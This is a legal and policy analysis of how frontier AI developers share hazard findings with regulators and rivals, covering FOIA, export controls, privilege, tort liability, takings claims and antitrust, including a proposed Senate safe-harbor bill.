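No general federal law stops an agency that tests models from passing what it learns to an agency that regulates them. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, are both part of the Commerce Department. On June 12, 2026, the department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

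Anthropic had released two versions of one model three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved the release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

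Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

A report from another company seems to have been the immediate trigger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

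There is no public evidence that the department relied on a hazard finding or test result that Anthropic had shared. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would deploy the models, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI may therefore have contributed to the decision, but it could have tested Fable after the release, as any customer could. The report does not quote Kessler saying that CAISI used anything from Anthropic.

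There is more evidence that the names of Anthropic's early users played a part in the June directive. Weeks before the release, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and the officials approved it. Anthropic later told them about roughly 50 more. Officials suspected one of the organizations, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China and considered export controls. They held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). But a person familiar with the matter said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the directive (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

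These accounts rest on anonymous sources and differ on an important detail. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* puts the Korean company among the later additions, while Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, seems to place it on the list that officials had approved. Kim also reports that officials began considering controls after Anthropic had gone several days without identifying the additional organizations, so sharing too little may have hurt Anthropic as much as sharing too much. Either way, the developer in the example with five items should expect that a regulator might act on its list of defenders, especially if any of them are foreign.

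Sharing information also helped Anthropic redeploy its models. It worked with the government on a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised to give officials more access to future models and their safeguards.

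A developer that wants to fight such an order has few clear options. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because customers only accessed the models remotely. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions, so a developer would probably have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators asked the administration how a company could present technical evidence in its defense and how officials would protect its confidential business information during the process.

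### Congress

FOIA states that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". The Justice Department reads this as covering each chamber and its committees, but not individual members who ask on their own behalf. A committee can also issue a subpoena.

The distinction applied to Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter that four House members sent Lutnick six days after the directive. They asked him to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports (records of attempts to defeat the model's safeguards) behind the decision, and to identify any outside evaluators who had helped prepare them. The members were not writing for a committee, so they could not compel an answer. If a committee had demanded the reports, a FOIA exemption would not have justified a refusal, even if the reports had contained Anthropic's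 own test results.

A developer would also struggle to stop the agency from complying. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), Ashland tried to prevent the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's confidential estimates of natural gas reserves. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the transfer, reasoning that courts should presume committees will handle such information responsibly.

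If a committee discloses the information, the developer has little recourse. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts, which include reading a document aloud at a hearing. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not question him about it. But committees often accept a private briefing or a redacted copy. A developer should ask the agency for advance notice of any congressional request, so it has time to negotiate.

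### Lawsuits and proof of knowledge

A FOIA exemption is not a privilege, so it does not protect a document from an opponent's demand in a lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit explained this in *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984), a case involving a regulator's investigation files. A hospital that sued a developer after an attack could therefore demand a hazard report that a journalist could not get through FOIA.

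The hospital would probably start with the developer's own files. Getting the government's copies is slower because agencies can forbid employees to hand over documents without a superior's permission. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule in *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951). The government can also claim its own privileges, including one for state secrets.

Judges can limit who sees sensitive documents, for example by allowing only the lawyers and their experts to read them. Such an order would probably keep competitors from learning the developer's training method, so discovery threatens the developer's defense more than its trade secrets.

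A hazard finding could help the hospital overcome a major difficulty in its case, which is that criminals, not the developer, attacked its network. A company is less likely to be liable for a stranger's crime if it could not have foreseen it. If the developer had reported before release that its model could break into similar networks, it could hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The hearsay rules would not keep the report out of evidence, because they don't apply to a party's own statements when its opponent uses them.

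Knowing about a risk can also increase the damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable. The tests were so damaging to Ford because there was evidence that managers, after seeing the results, put off cheap fixes they knew about.

Shared information is a bigger legal problem for a developer that publishes its weights. A closed developer can tell a jury that it planned to respond to any attack by blocking users and improving its filters. An open-weight developer has no effective control after release, so a plaintiff can argue that a pre-release finding required it to delay the release or keep the weights private. The developer might answer that someone else removed the safeguards, but the removal was also foreseeable if the developer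 had itself reported that it takes an afternoon.

Developers also have a good argument that consultation helps them. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and a developer can show care by inviting government experts to look for dangers, warning the makers of vulnerable software and delaying a release to fix problems. These steps also make it harder to prove the conscious disregard for safety that punitive damages often require. If a developer avoided officials, its own test results would still show what it knew. If it avoided testing as well, a plaintiff could argue that it should have known about the dangers.

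Consultation is only evidence, though, and a jury can find it insufficient. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician keep the damages she had won after she lost an arm because of an injected drug, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's warning label. A voluntary review of an AI model would probably protect a developer less than a formal drug approval. The government restricted Fable three days after its release, even though the model had reportedly been approved.

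A developer may be in the worst position if it receives a specific recommendation from officials and ignores it. It should record how it responded to each serious finding, including its reasons for rejecting any proposed fix. Those records could also be disclosed in a lawsuit, but without them the jury might see only the warning.

### Losing privilege

Most hazard findings are not privileged in the first place. Privilege does not cover facts, so an engineer's test results don't become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. A memo in which lawyers assess whether a release would be negligent is privileged, and it is one of the documents a plaintiff would most want to obtain.

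In most of the country, giving that memo to the government ends the privilege against everyone. The exception is the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states in the middle of the country and accepted "selective waiver" in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given privileged material to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in response to a subpoena, according to JD Supra's *Superman Case Unable to Save Selective Waiver Theory*. The court let Diversified keep the privilege against other parties out of concern that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate problems, according to Holland & Knight (2012).

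Every other federal appeals court that has considered the idea since then has rejected it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Rejects “Selective Waiver” of Attorney-Client Privilege*. The Ninth Circuit's decision matters most to AI companies because that court covers California. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the lawyer Marc Toberoff had given documents to federal prosecutors during a long dispute between DC Comics and the heirs of Superman's creators. DC Comics demanded the same documents. Toberoff asked the court to adopt the Eighth Circuit's rule, but it declined, according to Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012).

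The court's reasoning applies easily to pre-release consultation. The privilege exists to encourage people to be frank with their lawyers, and selective waiver would instead encourage them to be frank with the government. The court also held that the prosecutors' written promise not to give the documents to outsiders did not preserve the privilege.

Congress could change the rule. According to *Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty*, a bill introduced in the 108th Congress (2003–2004) would have allowed selective waiver for material given to the SEC, but it did not become law. The Second Circuit left some room for exceptions in 1993, when it suggested that a company might keep the separate protection for documents prepared for litigation if an agency had expressly agreed to keep them confidential.

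A developer can avoid most of the risk of waiving privilege by giving officials the test results without its lawyers' opinions. If it does share a privileged document, Federal Rule of Evidence 502 extends the waiver to other documents on the same subject only if the disclosure was intentional and fairness requires considering the documents together. Under CISA 2015, sharing cyber threat indicators with the federal government does not waive any privilege or other legal protection.

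### Remedies after a leak

Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who leaks a developer's secrets must lose their job and can go to prison for up to a year. Other federal laws punish theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to help a foreign government. But prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler* that the Trade Secrets Act gives companies no right to sue.

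The developer may be able to sue the government for damages if officials disclose its trade secrets. The drug company Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals said the Food and Drug Administration had posted its trade secrets on the agency's website. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit let the company's claim for damages proceed under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits over officials' wrongful conduct. The developer could also sue a competitor that knowingly used a leaked secret.

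If the government signed a binding contract to keep the information confidential, the developer can seek damages for breach, usually in the Court of Federal Claims. Companies that have only a non-binding memorandum of understanding with CAISI can't recover these damages, because the memorandum isn't a contract.

#### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

A developer may also have a constitutional claim, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get approval for its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish some of this data and use it to evaluate competitors' products.

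Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law had promised when it submitted each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Possible claim to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No express promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | Only limited protection, which Monsanto knew about | No, if the EPA followed the new law |

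Monsanto could reasonably expect the government to keep its data secret only because of an explicit promise, and the Court said that the Trade Secrets Act was not such a promise. A developer that relies on general secrecy laws is therefore in much the same position as Monsanto was before the 1972 law. The executive order's call for "appropriate" nondisclosure requirements offers some assurance, but it is far vaguer than that law.

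The case helps developers even less with hazard findings. In a footnote, the Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If published data revealed a pesticide's harmful side effects and customers stopped buying it, the lost sales would not count as a taking of the trade secret. By the same reasoning, a developer might get compensation if officials published its training method, but not for customers it lost because officials published its biology-risk assessment.

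The right to compensation also has practical limits. The Supreme Court would not stop the EPA from using Monsanto's data, because Monsanto could seek payment afterward. Courts generally find a taking only if officials acted with the government's authority, so a leak by a rogue employee probably doesn't qualify. If the government published an open-weight model's parameters ten days before the developer planned to, the developer could claim compensation only for the advantage lost in those ten days.

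### What a nondisclosure agreement can add

A nondisclosure agreement is most useful as proof of an explicit promise, which supports a claim to Exemption 4 and a claim for compensation under *Monsanto*. If an official with authority to bind the government signs it, it can also be the basis for a contract claim. The agreement can name the people who may see the information, limit their use of it to testing, require them to return or destroy copies, and require the agency to warn the developer before any disclosure.

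A confidentiality agreement can't make a record exempt from FOIA if no exemption applies, and it doesn't bind Congress or prevent a judge from ordering disclosure. It also generally can't preserve a privilege, as *Pacific Pictures* shows. Federal law also protects employees who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, whatever they have signed.

It is less certain whether an agreement with CAISI could stop the export-control office from using the same information. Both answer to the Commerce Secretary, and an official who runs a testing program may lack the authority to limit the secretary's national security powers. A developer could still ask for a clause requiring CAISI to get the developer's written consent before giving test results to another office. Even if officials agreed to the clause and followed it, it would not cover a report from another company, such as Amazon's.

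## When does coordination among developers break antitrust law?

Under antitrust law, rival developers are fairly free to share hazard findings and test models together, but an agreement between them to delay a release could be illegal even if their only motive is safety. Whether they can legally agree on which defenders get early access depends on the details. A developer that deals only with the government faces little antitrust risk, because the main antitrust rule applies only to agreements.

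### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal per se, meaning courts refuse to hear any justification for them. The main ones are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company can win such a case by showing, for example, that the agreement led to a better product.

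The rule of reason gives safety projects limited help because courts applying it consider only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether they were right about the danger. Developers can argue that joint testing makes their models more reliable, which customers value. They would have more trouble defending an agreed delay that mainly benefits people who never use the model.

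The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce section 1, but only the department can bring criminal charges. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. Approval from the federal agencies therefore removes only part of the risk.

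### Talking to officials and talking to rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply to a developer that consults officials and then decides by itself to delay a release, even if a rival does the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege more than similar behavior to bring a section 1 case.

The risk rises if officials carry messages between developers. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to restrict cheap showings of their films. The Supreme Court held that the trial court could infer, without direct evidence, that the distributors had agreed with one another. A White House email that listed five developers as recipients and asked them to hold back their models until March would look uncomfortably similar.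 Officials can reduce this risk by dealing with each developer separately and not passing on its plans to the others.

Encouragement from officials is not a defense to an antitrust claim. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their program. The Supreme Court held that the companies would have had no immunity even if those officials had tacitly approved it. A binding order is different, because a company that obeys one hasn't chosen to restrain trade. But Executive Order 14409 makes its review voluntary, so a developer would have trouble arguing that the review forced it to coordinate with a rival.

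### Four kinds of coordination

#### Swapping hazard findings

Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that even exchanging prices is not always harmful. The usual concern is that competitors will use what they learn to stop competing, and a technical report on a model's dangers raises that concern less than prices do.

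A hazard finding can reveal commercial plans. If a developer reports that its unreleased model can take over a corporate network, rivals learn how capable its next product is and can guess from the report's date when it will go on sale. Developers can remove such details or share the finding through an intermediary that does not reveal which company found the problem.

The developer in the example with five items could probably share its flaw report with a rival without breaking antitrust law. The two companies could also agree to keep the details secret until the software's maintainers had a patch, because that agreement would not limit the sale of any model.

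#### Testing together

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. Testing an unreleased model shows a company what its rival is about to sell, but a court would probably still apply the rule of reason, since joint research can improve both companies' products.

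A testing agreement might also include a short delay, such as a promise not to release a model until the other company finishes its tests. Courts are more lenient toward a restraint that helps a legitimate joint project work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers built a store together and agreed not to sell some of each other's products there. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because the promise helped make the project possible. A two-week wait for test results fits this reasoning much better than a promise to wait until both companies feel ready.

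#### Choosing early users

A company can generally choose its own customers, so a developer that chooses on its own which defenders to supply runs little risk. If it chooses them with a rival, the risk depends on what the two agree to. If they agree that one will serve the banks and the other the hospitals, they have divided up customers, which is normally illegal per se. Even a joint promise to charge defenders nothing could count as price fixing, because the Supreme Court has also condemned agreements on maximum prices.

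Two developers might instead agree to refuse access to a particular organization, which could be a group boycott. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), courts don't condemn every boycott outright, but they are more likely to condemn one if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Early access to a model that finds flaws in everyone's software might count as something competitors need. The developers would be safer if they exchanged specific evidence that an organization is a security threat and then each decided separately whether to refuse it access.

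#### Delaying a release

An agreement to delay a release looks like a limit on output, since it keeps a product off the market. The risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. Felstead's 2025 paper assesses four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on a model, and on similar models, after it fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

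| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
| Each developer signs separately with a shared auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Intermediate, because one company's failure still stops another's work |
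| A law requires the pause | None for complying with the law |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Developers have a reasonable argument for the rule of reason, because courts sometimes avoid per se condemnation when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. But even under the rule of reason, they would have to contend with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that defendants can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself endangers public safety.

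The same doctrine could limit pre-release consultation itself. Suppose several developers want to give the government 90 days with each new model instead of 30, but none wants to wait while its rivals launch. They could all agree to wait, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that antitrust fears would probably stop them. Its authors helped develop the proposal behind the pending Schiff–Banks bill, which would protect such agreements.

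A lawsuit is already testing how much evidence of an agreement a plaintiff needs. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down improving their products. They argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

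The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and contains no leaked documents, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the proposal in an essay, where he wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

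Altman's remarks alone seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, because a company can decide independently to follow a rival's public example. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms direct contact, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they wouldn't need to if a court found an agreement and applied the per se rule.

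### Existing protections and their limits

Developers can reduce the antitrust risk in several ways without a new law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these options leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The argument is fairly convincing for information sharing and testing, but much less so for joint delays.

#### CISA 2015

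Under CISA 2015, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat. This protection is stronger than a promise from the agencies because it also applies in private lawsuits.

Like the rest of the law, the exemption does not cover information such as hacking scores and biology-risk assessments. Under Section 1507 of the U.S. Code, the law also does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Two developers therefore can't use the exemption to swap their lists of defenders or their release dates, even if they attach them to a flaw report. If Congress lets the law expire on December 11, new exchanges will not be exempt.

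#### The 2014 statement and the withdrawn guidelines

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement to reassure companies afraid to share information about cyber threats. The agencies said antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. They explained that threat information is usually very technical, unlike information about prices, output or business plans, according to Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024).

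The same reasoning applies well to most hazard findings, but the statement is about cyber threats, and it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. Congress passed CISA 2015 the next year partly because companies were still uncertain.

The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the agencies issued in 2000, explained how they assessed joint projects of every kind and set out "safety zones" for projects they would not normally challenge. One zone covered groups with a combined share of no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered research projects if at least three independent competitors could do similar research. Neither zone covered conduct that was illegal per se.

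The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal took away a document that a company's lawyers could cite when approving a project, but it didn't make any collaboration illegal.

The leading developers probably lost less than smaller ones. Several of them together would easily have exceeded a 20% share, although they might have qualified for the research zone if enough capable rivals had stayed outside the project. A few startups testing models together could have relied on either zone. The agencies are now writing new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

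#### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. The agencies publish a notice naming the participants and describing the project's aims, but the act exempts the rest of the notification from FOIA.

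The act suits a planned program of joint testing. It is less useful when an engineer finds a dangerous jailbreak and wants to call a counterpart at another company immediately, because the notification process is designed for formal agreements. The act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a coordinated delay.

#### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

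Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing law most likely to protect a coordinated delay. It lets the government invite companies to form a voluntary agreement that serves national defense, and gives them a defense against antitrust claims for actions they take under the agreement. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

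Companies can't set up such an agreement by themselves. The government has to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, and the attorney general has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials supervise the meetings, and participants have to keep records that the antitrust agencies can inspect. Taking part in the review under Executive Order 14409 doesn't meet these conditions. Officials would have to start a separate process before developers could use the antitrust defense, which would cover only what the resulting agreement allowed.

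#### Joint petitions

Competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railroads campaigned for laws against truckers. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Noerr* should protect the request itself.

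The legal protection for petitioning the government doesn't cover a private agreement to do what the petitioners want the government to require. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court treated the refusal as an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers were trying to change a law. Developers can therefore ask Congress for a mandatory 90-day review, but they can't safely agree with each other to hold back their models until Congress requires one.

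#### Justice Department review letters

Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed project. The department answers in a business review letter, and the FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department cleared a plan for energy companies to exchange information about security threats through the Electric Power Research Institute, and it relied on the same reasoning for its 2014 statement.

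A favorable letter makes a federal lawsuit unlikely but doesn't rule one out, and it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. The department normally publishes the request and its reply, so developers would have to ask it to keep any hazard findings confidential. Reviews often take months, which is too slow for a 30-day consultation, though the department answered some requests much faster during the pandemic. Developers could avoid the delay by seeking approval for a standing procedure before they have a finding to share.

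It is unclear how sympathetic antitrust officials would be to safety collaborations among developers. A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about such collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. FTC Chair Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

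### How developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The agreement covers several kinds of findings about hazards that CISA 2015 may not cover, but a private contract can't create an antitrust exemption. Few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement or what they withhold.

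Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation attacks, which use a model's answers to copy it. The accounts and networks that the copiers use are useful evidence, but one company may see only some of them. Ten days later Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

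Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that because of antitrust concerns, members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, according to Just Security. The legal risk rises at roughly that point. Evidence of an attack is technical information, but a joint decision to block certain customers or limit new releases could be a boycott or an output restriction. The antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 may not apply, since the act doesn't clearly cover distillation.

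### Could early access shut out rivals?

Closed groups can also hurt the companies they leave out. Madhavi Singh made this objection to Project Glasswing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Anthropic formed the group of more than 40 companies to find and fix software flaws with the model Mythos Preview. Google could use the model to secure its browser before rival browser makers had access. The group included CrowdStrike, a large security company, but not its smaller competitors. Singh argued that the group could amount to an illegal joint refusal to deal, and that it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

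She also warned that safety can be a pretext. OpenAI initially held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it feared did not follow the full release. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the AI companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging".

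The best reply is that Mythos couldn't safely be released to everyone at once, because it finds flaws in everyone's software and a wider release would have given attackers more chances to misuse or copy it. Some of the benefits also reach companies outside the group, since a patch for a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. If Anthropic chose the members on its own, the group is easier to defend legally, because a company generally has no duty to share its product with its customers' competitors. The objection would be stronger if members had helped decide whom to exclude.

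But a legitimate reason to start with 40 companies doesn't justify every choice of member, or keeping the group closed indefinitely. Singh recommends a Justice Department review that could limit how long the exclusive access lasts and stop members from using the model to improve their commercial products. A developer could adopt similar limits without a review, publish its membership criteria, and let excluded companies apply. These steps would help an open-weight developer less if its closed-model competitors agreed on a safety standard that no downloadable model could meet. The developer could challenge the standard in court, but by then its customers might already have chosen a closed model.

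## What would an antitrust safe harbor for AI safety change?

A bill in Congress would make it clearly legal for rival developers to share hazard findings, which they can probably do already. It would also let them agree to delay a release, which is much riskier under current law. The bill's rules on delays leave more room for abuse than its fairly careful rules on sharing, partly because its ban on price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets does not apply to agreements to delay.

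Senators Adam Schiff (D-CA) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta (R-OH) and George Whitesides (D-CA) introduced a companion bill in the House. The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defense against distillation, but it covers much more. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

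### The six risks

The bill protects cooperation only on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", meaning the potential for AI to do at least one of the following:

1. seriously threaten national security because a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distills, weaponizes, builds or deploys it;
2. substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
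3. disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause its operators to lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or public health;
4. substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down the AI itself;
5. improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
6. have security weaknesses that create a substantial risk of those harms, or that let someone gain unauthorized access for a covered nation's benefit.

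This list covers some information that CISA 2015 may not. A model's high score on a set of hacking tasks probably isn't a cyber threat indicator, but it is good evidence that the model could help build a cyber weapon. A biology-risk assessment is also clearly covered. The list leaves out more ordinary problems, such as fraud and false answers, unless they lead to one of the six risks.

The bill sets no threshold for how likely a harm must be, and it names no official to decide whether a risk qualifies. The developers would have to judge that themselves, and a court might disagree years later.

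### Sharing a biology-risk result

The sharing exemption lets two or more "non-Federal entities" exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without notifying the government. "Non-Federal entities", a term from CISA 2015, include nonprofits as well as companies, so an outside testing group could take part. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff.

The participants must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, which includes identifying, testing and reducing it. The bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have other purposes, but doesn't define "insubstantial". Anyone who receives information must also use it for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

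Suppose a developer's unreleased model seems able to help a novice with a difficult step in producing a pathogen. The developer isn't sure its test is reliable, so it sends the result and the test questions to a competitor, which runs the test on its own model.

The sharing exemption should cover this exchange. Helping to develop a biological weapon is a listed risk, and evaluating that risk is a listed purpose. The exchange should qualify even if the competitor's model turns out to be harmless, because the bill covers testing for a potential danger. The competitor could meet its obligations by giving the result only to its safety staff.

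Adding other information would weaken the developer's position. If the developer included its launch date, a court might accept that the competitor needed to know how long the two companies had to fix the problem. A customer list would be harder to justify, and the bill expressly excludes exchanges of price or cost information from protection.

The bill's main benefit for an exchange like this would be legal certainty. The Just Security article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which gave the sponsors input on the bill. It acknowledges that the antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 may not have changed much about what the law allowed, but argues that company lawyers need a clear rule before they can let researchers contact counterparts at other companies directly.

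The bill would protect the two developers only from antitrust claims. Unlike CISA 2015, it would not give them immunity from other lawsuits over sharing, preserve privilege or limit how regulators use shared findings. If the developer also sent its result to CAISI, FOIA would apply to the government's copy just as it does now.

### Holding back open weights for 60 days

The delay exemption lets companies agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI if their only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. Before they start, they must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

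The best argument for this exemption is that a single company can defeat a delay by releasing its model anyway. As a Just Security article points out, if several American companies have comparable models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one of them to copy their abilities.

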